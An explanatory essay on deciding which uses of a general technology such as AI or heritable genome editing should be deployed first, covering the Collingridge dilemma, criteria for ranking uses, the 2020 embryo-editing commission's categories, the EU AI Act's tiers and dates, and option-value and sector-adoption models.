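# Choosing which uses to deploy first when introducing a powerful technology

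## What it means to choose the first uses

Deployment order is the sequence in which uses, users or places receive a new technology. It matters most for general technologies such as genetic engineering or artificial intelligence (AI), where one capability serves many purposes with very different benefits and risks. A first use is one of the technology's earliest practical applications. Governments and companies sometimes choose first uses deliberately, but at other times the order depends on who had money and a pressing problem. Scholars have argued since at least 1980 over how a society can steer a technology before it can see the effects. One answer is to introduce the technology in stages and learn along the way.

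Suppose a company has just trained an AI model that can read medical scans, screen claims for welfare benefits, find flaws in software and guide weapons. Which of these uses should the company offer first?

Reading medical scans is an obvious first use of AI because few people object to finding cancers earlier, and a radiologist can look at the same image and overrule the machine. England has launched a £10 million trial to find out whether AI-assisted tools improve early detection of breast cancer. It will involve nearly 700,000 women at 30 sites over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026; The Citizen, same title, 2026). The Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it would not meet the immediate need for more radiologists (*'Real potential but not a quick fix'*).

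Screening benefit claims is less physically dangerous but probably more contentious. An agency can restore a payment that it wrongly stopped, but the family may have missed the rent by then, and claimants cannot switch to another provider. The dispute is unsettled, but public agencies have used AI for years to detect fraud in benefit applications, according to a brief written for them by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit (CDT, 2025). The brief also warns agencies against assuming that AI is the answer to any particular problem.

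Whether a tool for finding software flaws helps or harms depends almost entirely on who holds it, since a maintainer can repair a flaw that an attacker would exploit. Giving defenders earlier or fuller access to a capability than others is called differential access. It is closely related to differential technology development, which means changing the relative timing of technologies so that risk-reducing ones arrive before risk-increasing ones. Weapons are an extreme case. Many people reject this use outright, and its irreversibility (the chance that nobody can withdraw it once it proves harmful) is high, because a state that has fielded such weapons will hesitate to give them up while its rivals keep theirs.

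These comparisons involve both contention and risk, which people often confuse. Contention is how strongly people disagree about whether to allow a use. Risk is how likely the use is to do harm, and how much. For example, AI in mammography may provoke little opposition even though a missed tumour can kill. People may strongly oppose a benefits system even if the agency can repair most of its errors.

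### Uses, users, places and autonomy

A company can stagger users and uses at the same time, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-3. From June 2020, it let outside developers and researchers call the model from their own programs. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes a small private trial at the start, limits on volume, a review of each customer's intended use, and a pilot of long-form writing with a handful of customers. OpenAI dropped its waiting list once it was more confident that it could catch misuse.

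The third choice is where to deploy the technology first. A trial at 30 screening sites confines any harm to those sites and leaves the rest of the country for comparison.

The fourth is autonomy, meaning how much the system does without a person's approval. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) sets out four stages for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. An assisted agent recommends and a human decides. A collaborative agent plans and works with people. An agent with supervised autonomy performs limited tasks alone, with human review, and one with governed autonomy acts more freely within rules that outsiders can audit. Moving to the next stage should depend on demonstrated reliability. This kind of condition, when set in advance, is called a gate. *The Deployment Wall* (2026) similarly recommends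 that businesses prove their controls on an assistant that only makes suggestions before extending its autonomy.

These orderings interact. A tool that marks suspicious areas for a radiologist and a tool that clears healthy scans with no human reader are both "AI for mammograms", but the difference between them may matter more than the type of scan. A plan to start with medicine therefore needs to specify for whom, where, and with how much human checking.

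### Order is separate from speed

Much of the public argument about AI concerns pace. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a slow transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks, would give institutions time to understand and regulate it. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* presents the same idea as "iterative deployment", in which the company releases each system, learns from it, and applies the lessons to the next. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research and the first-named author of its 2022 account, objected that this document tilted the company towards releasing models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

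That dispute is about when to release a model and who bears the burden of proof. Settling it would still leave open which uses should come first. A health service could put AI scheduling into every hospital within a year and refuse AI diagnosis for ten. A cautious developer could wait for years and then release everything to everybody on one day, without putting any use first. The two questions become one only when a developer cannot release a model for some uses and not others. A developer that publishes a general model for anyone to download is close to that position, whereas one that keeps the model behind an interface can still review customers and refuse some of them.

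### The proposal and what it takes for granted

The proposal is to start with uses that promise large benefits and provoke little dispute, watch them closely, and expand into more contested uses as evidence and legitimacy grow. Legitimacy here means that the people affected believe a use, and those who control it, are acceptable.

The strongest version of the argument is that people learn what a technology does partly by making mistakes with it. It is better to make those mistakes in uses where the benefits outweigh them and most of the public agrees the attempt was worthwhile. Delaying contested uses also preserves option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

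The proposal to choose a technology's first uses assumes that early uses change the prospects of later ones. This goes further than saying that good uses should come before bad ones, which few people would dispute. If early uses had no such effect, a government could judge each application on its own merits, and the order would be a matter of convenience.

*From Siloed Algorithms to Compliance-First Agentic Platforms* (2026) recommends a small version of this plan for hospitals. A hospital would first set up an oversight body, then start with documentation or scheduling, where the value is visible and the clinical risk is lower, and then widen the rollout. This order is expected to build confidence among staff and provide early proof of value. The first uses are chosen for their low risk, and they also happen to cause little contention. In the benefits office, the low-risk uses would not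 be the least contentious ones.

Four assumptions hold the proposal up.

One assumption behind choosing first uses is that evidence from one use carries over to others. A hospital whose scheduling tool never double-books a clinic learns a good deal about its data systems but very little about whether the model can spot a tumour. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3 is somewhat encouraging. The company had prepared for political disinformation and malware, but then met spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of outputs because it thought long texts were the danger, but its long-form pilot showed that the cap had little effect on violations. Real use corrected that wrong guess, although the account comes from a company with an interest in showing that it learns from deployment, and the lessons came from the uses it had opened. *An Ethical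 Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (Van de Poel, 2015) gives a clearer example of evidence that does not carry over. In more than fifty years of running nuclear plants, engineers have learned a lot about reactors but very little about storing waste safely for up to 10,000 years.

The proposal also needs trust to carry over from one use of the technology to another, perhaps under a different institution. When success or failure in one use affects trust in another, or the rules for it, the effect is called a spillover. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a "transfer of trust" when an institution that people already trust endorses or oversees an AI application, and describes this transfer as more complex than a one-way flow. Even in its simple form, though, the transfer is from an institution to a technology, not from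 one use to another. A patient who trusts a hospital's scan reader has no obvious reason to accept a welfare ministry's fraud detector.

Someone must also be able to enforce the order of uses. This gets harder as a capability becomes cheap and widely held. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, the environmental lawyer Parson cites gene-editing kits on sale for about $200. Once hobbyists own the tool, authorities have to police what people do with it, which is harder than policing a few laboratories and more likely to intrude on personal liberty.

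Finally, it must be possible to stop the expansion. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a study of biofuels, observes that calling an introduction an experiment implies that people can cancel it, adjust it or withdraw from it. The label alone does not give them the means to do so. A system that the public accepted for one purpose may spread to others (function creep). It may also become locked in, so that an early choice persists because switching has become too costly, even if a better choice exists.

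### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, gave this difficulty its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know about them and be able to change the technology, but these two conditions tend to hold at different times. Early on, change is easy but nobody can see what needs changing. Collingridge wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

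*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and legislators could easily have altered how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. Later generations saw the damage plainly but found change very hard. This is partly because altering one mature technology means altering many others that have grown up around it. Parson adds that there is also a political reason, because firms and users gain an interest in keeping the technology and defend it.

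Collingridge's remedy was to favour decisions that are easy to correct, where people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and undo it at little expense. He thought better forecasting would not help much. He recommended keeping several options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he drew from cases such as high-rise housing, nuclear power and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

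The dilemma describes a tendency, and the record since 1980 is better than its bleakest reading would predict. Parson finds that industrial democracies have controlled many technological risks well, especially where a new product does harm through a familiar mechanism such as a known pollutant. Regulators did bring car pollution under control, though only after millions of dirty cars were on the road. Control has been hardest for general capabilities with many uses, where the harm depends on how people respond, and for loosely defined technologies grouped under one name. Parson puts AI in the second category. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment, which is consistent with Parson's view.

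Ordering the uses is an attempt to ease the dilemma by starting with one application at limited scale. Its effects begin to show before the other applications have customers, suppliers or infrastructure that would make them hard to change, so decision-makers can still use what they learn to redesign or refuse those later uses. Harm is also easier to predict for a narrow use. An AI system that reads mammograms will mainly miss cancers or raise false alarms, while the harms "AI" in general might do are too varied for anyone to list. Screening programmes already know how to count both kinds of error.

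Van de Poel developed the most careful version of this approach, drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper's case for piecemeal social experiments. Because prediction will always miss some effects of a new technology, van de Poel argues, society should treat its introduction as an experiment and hold it to standards like those for medical research. The framework's sixteen conditions include exhausting laboratory and field tests first, monitoring the effects, scaling up deliberately, avoiding lock-in and remaining able and willing to stop. None of them gives priority to uncontroversial uses. The closest condition requires approval by democratically legitimate bodies, which a controversial use might also win. Starting with uncontroversial uses is therefore an addition to the experimental approach and needs its own defence.

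Staging also has drawbacks. An early use may settle the design for all the others, as naval reactors did for much of nuclear power. Waiting also means that everyone whom a later use would have helped goes without it in the meantime. Economists have modeled this trade-off formally in a model of gradual adoption.

Croy's more basic objection to Collingridge is that his advice to spend money on flexibility gave no way to decide how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. People who know nothing about the consequences have no reason to prefer one path to another. Croy concludes that control always requires some ability to predict, that this ability comes in degrees, and that developers should keep some easily corrected options among those they pursue. Choosing a safe first use also requires a forecast, but a more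 modest one than Collingridge thought impossible, because it covers one application for a few years.

### Who makes the choice

Developers usually act earliest, by deciding which customers to admit and which uses to support, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Regulators can forbid particular applications in advance or set conditions that must be met first. Parson recommends advance restrictions as one response to deep uncertainty, while conceding that they would break with a legal culture in which new technologies go ahead unless someone shows a compelling reason against them. Buyers also choose, though they often don't describe it that way. For example, a welfare agency that buys a fraud detector before an appointment-booking system has decided which use its claimants will encounter first.

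Van de Poel notes that a social experiment may have no identifiable experimenter because so many people are involved, so his framework requires a clear division of responsibility for monitoring, adapting and stopping the technology. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in decisions about it but, as Genus and Stirling point out, he never explained how to identify them beforehand or how to give them influence against more powerful parties. Without a way to do both, the agency and its supplier will decide the order of uses between themselves.

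## How possible first uses can be ranked

Possible first uses can be compared on seven criteria that cover most of what matters: the size of the benefit and who receives it, the severity of the harm, how reversible the effects are, how quickly errors show, whether the people exposed have consented, how contested the use is, and how much people can learn from it about later uses.

Existing scoring schemes cover only part of this list. The *Framework for Identifying Highly Consequential AI Use Cases*, by the Special Competitive Studies Project (a policy group) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, is a guide for US regulators deciding which AI uses deserve attention. Regulators score a use's harms on eight factors and its benefits on six. None of the fourteen factors measures how strongly people object to a use or how much others could learn from it.

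### The seven criteria

The benefit of a use is how much better it is than the best alternative, which may not involve AI. Who benefits also matters, because the risk may fall on someone else. In breast screening, the woman who might benefit from a more accurate reading also bears the risk of a less accurate one. In fraud scoring, taxpayers save money, but errors harm claimants.

Severity depends on how badly a use harms each person, how many people it harms, how long the harm lasts and whether it falls mainly on one group. During the COVID-19 pandemic, California's employment department bought an AI system to catch fraudulent benefit claims. Srinivasan and Laird (2025) recount in *To AI or Not to AI* that the system led to 1.1 million claims being invalidated, more than half of them legitimate.

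Irreversibility here means how hard a use is to withdraw, not whether the harm it causes is permanent. If software misses a cancer, the harm to the patient may be permanent, but the hospital can switch the software off the next morning. A companion app might do only mild harm to each child and still be very hard to withdraw once millions of children are attached to it and many companies sell similar apps.

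Errors also differ in how quickly people can detect them. In October 2023 New York City released a chatbot to advise small businesses, and it sometimes described illegal practices by landlords as legal. A housing lawyer could spot that mistake in one reading. It would take years to find out whether a companion app had made ten-year-olds worse at keeping friends.

Consent is fairly easy to judge when an adult can refuse the technology and still get the service. It is harder when parents agree on a child's behalf, and impossible when the person affected does not exist yet, as with an edited embryo.

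The last two criteria are how disputed a use is and how much people could learn from it about later uses. These can conflict, because the least disputed use may be too unlike the later ones for people to learn much about them.

### Low contention and low risk come apart

Few people argue about the software that controls railway signals. Yet the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the EU law of that name, lists AI safety components in transport as a high-risk use because a failure could endanger lives.

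Embryo research shows the opposite mismatch. Scientists can edit a human embryo in the laboratory without intending to start a pregnancy, so no child bears the risk. The National Academies and the Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) calls this research scientifically essential but acknowledges that it raises ethical issues of great importance. Someone who regards the embryo as a person would deny that the risk is low, so how risky a use looks depends partly on whose harm one counts.

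### A worked example with invented scores

The scores below are invented. They run from 1 to 5, and a higher score always means a stronger reason to deploy that use first.

| Criterion | Second reader of breast scans | Fraud scoring of benefit claims | Companion for children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and spread of benefit | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mildness of harm | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Speed at which errors show | 3 | 3 | 1 |
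| Consent | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Low contention | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total of these five** | **19** | **11** | **13** |
| Ease of withdrawal | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Learning for later uses | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total of all seven** | **26** | **19** | **16** |

On the first five criteria, the scan reader comes first, the companion second and fraud scoring last. Counting irreversibility and learning as well keeps the scan reader first but puts fraud scoring ahead of the companion. The agency can stop using its fraud scores and go back to caseworkers, and what it learns about appeals and biased data would help it judge other automated decisions.

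The reversal is fragile. If the agency dismissed its caseworkers after buying the system, withdrawal would become much harder. Lowering the score for ease of withdrawal from 4 to 1 would tie fraud scoring with the companion at 16. Doubling the weights on consent and contention would also produce a tie, at 22 each. The choice of weights is a value judgement that cannot be settled by arithmetic.

Adding up the scores also has technical problems. SCSP and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory warn that numbers like these only rank things relative to each other, so a 4 is not exactly twice a 2. A sum also lets a high score on one criterion offset a terrible score on another. For example, fraud scoring gets 19 points even though claimants have almost no choice about it.

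A cut-off avoids this. Suppose no use may go first if it scores 1 on any criterion. Fraud scoring then fails on consent, the companion fails on withdrawal and on how quickly errors show, and only the scan reader is left. However, this rule may exclude a use with enormous benefits because of one bad score. The best-known official ranking of first uses, for editing human embryos, relied on cut-offs.

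### Which edited embryos could come first

In November 2018 the world learned that He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, had edited embryos that became twins. The edit targeted a gene called CCR5, in an attempt to make the children resistant to HIV. The US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society then convened a commission with members from ten countries. The commission took no position on whether any country should permit heritable editing, which changes DNA that later generations can inherit. It asked which uses could responsibly come first if a country did permit it, and concluded that a first use must meet four conditions:

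1. The target is a serious monogenic disease, meaning one that a fault in a single gene causes and that brings severe illness or early death.
2. The edit turns the harmful variant into a version that is common in the population and known not to cause disease.
3. Nobody is born from an edited embryo that did not carry the disease in the first place, since that person would have borne the risk for no possible benefit.
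4. The parents have no other way to have a genetically related child without the disease, or their chances are extremely poor.

The commission then sorted the possible uses into six categories.

| Category | Use | Could it come first? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Serious single-gene disease that all of a couple's children would inherit | Yes. Embryo testing cannot help, because every embryo carries the disease |
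| B | Serious single-gene disease that only some of the children would inherit | Only in a very small subset. Most couples can select a healthy embryo instead |
| C | Less serious single-gene conditions, such as a treatable form of high cholesterol or inherited deafness | No. The benefit may not outweigh the unknown harms, and some deaf people reject the idea that deafness is something to avoid |
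| D | Diseases that many genes influence, such as type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia | No. One edit would usually do very little, and the same genes may have other important functions |
| E | Other changes, such as resistance to HIV, greater height or abilities new to humans | No. Scientists cannot yet assess the long-term effects, and the social objections are strong |
| F | Infertility with a single-gene cause | No. It would require eggs or sperm grown from stem cells, which did not yet exist |

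Categories A and B can involve the same edit, as with cystic fibrosis. If both parents have the disease, all their embryos will have it too, and the couple belongs in Category A. If both parents are healthy carriers, the couple belongs in Category B, and about three-quarters of their embryos will be free of the disease. A clinic can find those embryos by preimplantation genetic testing, which is done on IVF embryos before one is transferred to the womb. The National Academies and the Royal Society estimate that 80 to 90% of testing cycles in which an embryo reaches diagnosis yield an unaffected one. Editing would therefore add little for most of these couples. It would also expose healthy embryos to needless risk, because scientists would edit at the single-cell stage, before they could tell which embryos had the disease.

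The exception within Category B covers couples who can expect at most a quarter of their embryos to be unaffected and who have already had at least one unsuccessful cycle of testing. Even then, scientists would first need a reliable way to ensure that nobody was born from a needlessly edited embryo.

This ranking gives the most weight to safety and the lack of alternatives, at the expense of some learning. Category B contains more than a million couples worldwide. For a typical disease gene, chance alone would produce only about four to eight Category A couples in every ten billion, although there are more where a disease is common or relatives often marry. The commission thought that 10 to 20 couples would be enough for the initial studies, which would show whether the edit worked safely and whether pregnancies followed. But a country would want to know much more before approving the second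 use. The initial studies could not show whether editing improves on embryo testing for couples in Category B. That would take a randomised trial with many more participants, and long-term effects would also need much larger studies.

*Reactions to the National Academies/Royal Society Report on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Angrist, Barrangou and colleagues, 2020) collects responses from about three dozen experts. Many approved of the report's narrow path to clinical use. Renzong Qiu, a Chinese bioethicist, argued that only a path this narrow could make clinical use scientifically valid and ethically acceptable.

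The sociologist John Evans argued that, because Category A had barely enough couples for a trial, the real goal was presumably the more controversial applications. He compared the plan to building a very expensive bridge to a remote island and then telling society that it need not use the bridge. The commission did plan for expansion, but the next step it described was a trial among more couples in Category B, who also face serious disease. It required an international body to assess anything further. Evans's suspicion about motives goes beyond this evidence. His point that the first use would create momentum for later ones is stronger, because a clinic equipped for Category A would have most of what it needed for the other categories.

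Other critics objected that the commission had made moral choices while claiming not to. The philosopher Bryan Cwik pointed out that limiting early use to serious single-gene disease is itself a strong ethical position. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis noticed that an international summit in 2015 had called for "broad societal consensus", whereas the 2020 report mentioned only debate and engagement, and she asked who would decide whether there had been enough. I think Cwik is right, and his point applies to every such ranking, including the invented one above.

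Robert Ranisch, an ethicist, identified a dilemma that remains however the uses are ranked. Doctors must establish safety before the first clinical use, but only clinical use can finally prove it. Most first trials of a medicine involve a sick patient who may benefit and can consent. In this case, the patient would exist only because of the trial, so not running it would avoid the risk altogether.

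Bob Williamson, a retired geneticist, thought the commission should have considered a much larger benefit. About 100 million people carry two copies of a gene variant, APOE4, that greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. If uses were ranked first by the size of their benefit, these people's children would be obvious candidates. The commission put Alzheimer's risk in Category D because the gene explains only part of the risk and an edit might have unwanted effects. That seems reasonable for a first use, but it means a safety cut-off can exclude a use with a large potential benefit.

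LaTasha Hoskins Lee, of the National Minority Quality Forum, raised the question of who goes first. Some people with sickle cell disease, already the subjects of trials that edit cells in existing patients, feared that researchers would "figure it out on us" and move on to other diseases. They might bear the early risks and then be unable to afford the finished treatment. A ranking that scores only the use would leave out this problem, since the people who take the risk may not be the ones who eventually benefit.

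Private companies may not wait for officials to decide which uses come first. Stein (2026), in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, reported that Origin Genomics, a New York startup, hopes to show that the benefits of editing disease-causing genes in embryos outweigh the risks.

### The EU's risk tiers

The EU's AI Act also sorts uses, but by the duties they carry rather than by which should come first. It bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. It allows high-risk uses if their providers meet demanding requirements. These uses include exam scoring, software that sorts job applications, and some systems that control access to essential services. A third tier mainly carries transparency duties, and the Act leaves the rest largely unregulated.

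The timetable has created an order of its own. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary that its research service updated in October 2026, the dates are now as follows:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
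| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses that the law lists by purpose, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside products that other safety laws already cover |

The last two dates are later than the EU first planned. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance, and the first appeared only in October 2026. Lawmakers adopted the postponement on 29 May 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the law's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the EU has only delayed the problem. People who worry about those systems object instead that companies can go on selling them for another year or more before the special rules apply.

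The tiers would rank the three uses in the worked example differently. The scan reader would probably count as high-risk because it is a medical product, and a system that decides who gets benefits probably would too. The children's companion would probably face lighter duties, unless it exploited children's vulnerability in a harmful way, which the law bans. So the use that came first in the example would carry heavier duties than the one that came last. The rankings differ because the tiers reflect how much care a use requires, while a deployment order also depends on the use's benefits and what deploying it would teach.

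### Whose objections get counted

A use can look uncontroversial because the people it affects are few or have little voice. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested this for welfare decisions in three studies with 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. The studies described AI systems that would decide claims faster than public servants but wrongly reject more people.

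The first study used a sample of 987 Americans, representative by age, gender and ethnicity. For each of 36 combinations of speed and error, participants rated their preference on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves. In the other half, welfare claimants tried to answer as non-claimants would, and vice versa. Those answering for themselves would accept, on average, 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. But claimants were less willing to use the AI in all 36 combinations, by an average of 5.9 points.

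The gap between claimants and non-claimants is modest, at six points out of a hundred. Claimants made up about a fifth of the sample, so their extra reluctance lowers the national average by only about 1.2 points. An official who looked only at that average would see roughly what non-claimants think.

Asking non-claimants to imagine themselves as claimants does not solve the problem. The second study included 1,462 people in Britain, 48% of whom received Universal Credit, a state benefit. The gap was almost the same, at 5.7 points. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to accept AI by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Claimants judged non-claimants' views almost exactly. Knowing a claimant or having claimed other benefits made no detectable difference to non-claimants' guesses.

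Promising a human appeal did not change the British participants' preferences, even though those who were told they could appeal to a public servant believed it. Even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a person, the average answer was 45.4, slightly in favor of the human.

The third study, in December 2024, asked 800 Americans to choose between pairs of AI systems. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, while the two groups weighed errors similarly. The difference over speed affects both the benefit score and the contention score. Governments promote these systems by saying claimants will get their money sooner, but claimants seem to value that less than other people suppose.

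These were hypothetical choices by members of an online panel, and the first two studies date from 2022, so the exact levels of support may have changed. But the gap appeared in both countries. A sensible precaution is to score contention separately among the people a use affects, and to adopt their score whenever it is less favourable than the public's. This would be difficult for a children's companion, because most of the people available to survey would be parents.

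## What early uses teach before commitments become irreversible

Suppose a new use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 in each of two years. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful, in which case the second year brings a loss of 6 instead of a gain of 1. By the start of the second year, everyone will know whether it is harmful.

Suppose a use brings a benefit of 1 in its first year, followed by an 80% chance of another 1 and a 20% chance of a loss of 6. If nobody can withdraw the use once it has begun, starting now is worth 1 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6. A government that waits gives up the first year's benefit but then goes ahead only if it learns that the loss won't occur, so waiting is worth 0.8. It should therefore wait, even though starting now would be better than never starting.

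If the government can withdraw the use, starting now is worth 1.8, because the government collects the first year's benefit and stops if it learns the use is harmful. The simplest argument for putting reversible uses first is that this use should start today, even though the irreversible use, with the same benefits and chance of harm, should not.

Option value goes back to two papers from 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. The standard example is a forest that a government can clear now or later but cannot restore. Fisher and Hanemann's *Option Value* (1989) defines the term as the gain from being able to learn, provided one has not yet committed. In the example above, a government that waited and learned nothing would face an expected loss of 0.4 in the second year,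 so it would never start, and waiting would be worth nothing. The chance to learn raises the value of waiting from 0 to 0.8, so the option value is 0.8. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, instead compares waiting with the best immediate commitment, which gives 0.2 but leads to the same decision.

The risk of irreversible harm does not always justify waiting. If the chance of harm were 10%, starting now would be worth 1.3 and waiting only 0.9. Waiting becomes the better choice only when that chance exceeds one in six. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses, since a hospital that delays a good diagnostic tool will lose patients it could have saved. If the first year's benefit were 1.3 instead of 1, starting now would be better even at a 20% chance of harm, by 0.9 to 0.8.

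The practical importance of option value is less clear. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. A government choosing which uses to deploy first may likewise lose more by misjudging their benefits than by ignoring their option value.

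### A model with many sectors

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extended this reasoning to a whole economy in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have uses that cause serious harm, such as disinformation, mass unemployment or AI-aided cyberattacks, an outcome they call a disaster. If a disaster happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damages, and some cannot switch back to the old one.

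Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. In one numerical example, the probability is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster is therefore mild evidence that none is coming. The odds of a disaster start at 1 to 4, fall by about 5% with each such year, and reach about 1 to 11 after 20 years.

An imaginary planner who wants the greatest total benefit switches a sector to the new technology when the yearly gain exceeds the expected cost of getting stuck with it:

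αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g₀) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| N, O | Quality of the new and old technologies | Equal at the start |
| α | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| g, g₀ | Yearly growth in the quality of the new and old technologies | 2.6% and 2% |
| μ | Current probability that a disaster is coming | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which it arrives, if it is coming | 5% |
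| η | Chance that the sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| δ | Yearly damages after a disaster, per unit of quality | From 1 to 5, depending on the sector |
| ρ | Discount rate, by which future benefits count for less | 4% |

The left side of the inequality is the extra output the sector gets this year. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and the sector is stuck. The bracket is what the sector would lose from then on by being stuck, which is the old technology's output it can no longer get plus the amount by which damages exceed the new technology's output.

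By year 30, for example, the probability of a disaster has fallen to 5.3% and the new technology is 20% better than the old one. A sector with damages of 2 gains 19.7% of the old technology's output each year by switching, more than its expected loss of 17.9%, so it should switch. With damages of 3, the expected loss is 29.2%, so the sector should wait.

Solving the inequality for δ gives the highest damages, L, at which a sector should adopt. With r standing for O/N, the old technology's quality as a share of the new one's:

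L = α + (ρ − g) × [(α − r)/(μλη) − r/(ρ − g₀)]

L rises as the perceived risk of disaster falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one. Sectors therefore adopt the new technology in order of their damages, starting with the least harmful. The table applies the formula at ten-year intervals, assuming no disaster has occurred. The last column repeats the calculation for a technology that improves by 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%.

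| Year | Probability that a disaster is coming | Sectors using the new technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 13% | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

With slower growth, no sector should adopt the technology until about year 18. Adoption should then accelerate until every sector has switched soon after year 43. Actual adoption of AI has been very different. ChatGPT had 100 million users two months after its launch.

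The 20% is double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, because the model also covers lesser disasters. The inputs are rough guesses, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain they are, so the shape of the path is more informative than the dates.

Reversibility affects the order too. In year 30, a sector with a 50% chance of getting stuck with the technology should adopt it if damages are below 2.2. If the chance were 25%, the threshold would rise to 3.9. A more harmful use can therefore come before a milder one if it is easier to withdraw. The model doesn't account for public disagreement, so it supports starting with uses that are low in harm and easy to reverse, whether or not they are the least contentious.

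### Why a faster technology might spread more slowly

In the table, the faster-growing technology starts earlier, near year 9, but falls behind from about year 22 and doesn't reach every sector until about year 59. This seems odd, because a better technology should be more attractive.

Damages grow with the technology's quality. An AI system that writes more persuasively, for example, also produces more persuasive disinformation. When benefits grow almost as fast as the planner discounts them, most of their value lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of it. Fast growth also raises the present value of a lasting harm. A harm that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6% a year forever, discounted at 4%, has a present value of 71. If it grows by 3.8%, the present value is 500. At that rate, getting stuck with a harmful use does so much damage that avoiding it dominates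 the decision.

The result that faster growth slows adoption depends heavily on assumptions about damages. The summary of Acemoglu and Lensman's 2023 working paper stated it for damages proportional to the technology's productivity, and the published version added that the damages must be large. If damages are smaller than the sector's output, faster growth speeds up adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that faster growth also speeds up adoption when damages are a fixed amount.

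The finding is also sensitive to the discount rate. If the rate is 5% instead of 4% and everything else stays the same, the formula puts the slower technology in 58% of sectors at year 30 and the faster one in 89%. The faster technology then stays ahead until both have reached every sector. This one-point change is enough to overturn the finding, and economists have argued about the right rate for decades. The case for gradual adoption is more robust, since adoption remains gradual in all of these variants.

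### Why firms may adopt in the wrong order

Companies do not bear all the damage they cause, so a firm that decides for itself compares L with its private damages, which may be much lower than the damages to society. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by setting private damages at the square root of social damages. Under slower growth, firms would then have adopted the technology in 92% of sectors by year 30, while the planner would have allowed it in 29%.

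In that illustration the firms adopt too early but in the right order. Firms can also adopt in the wrong order. Suppose a hospital would cause damages of 2 and bear all of them, while a social media company would cause damages of 4 through disinformation but bear only 1.2. With slower growth, the planner would let the hospital adopt in about year 29 and the company near year 40. If each decided for itself, the hospital would still adopt in year 29, but the company would adopt in year 21. The more harmful use would come first because other people bear most of the harm.

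A uniform tax on using the new technology cannot change the order in which firms adopt it. It raises costs equally for everyone, so the firm with lower private damages still moves first. A tax high enough to hold the company back until year 40 would hold the hospital back even longer. A different tax for each sector would correct the order if it equalled the expected damage that the firm ignores, but the government would need detailed knowledge of every sector to set it.

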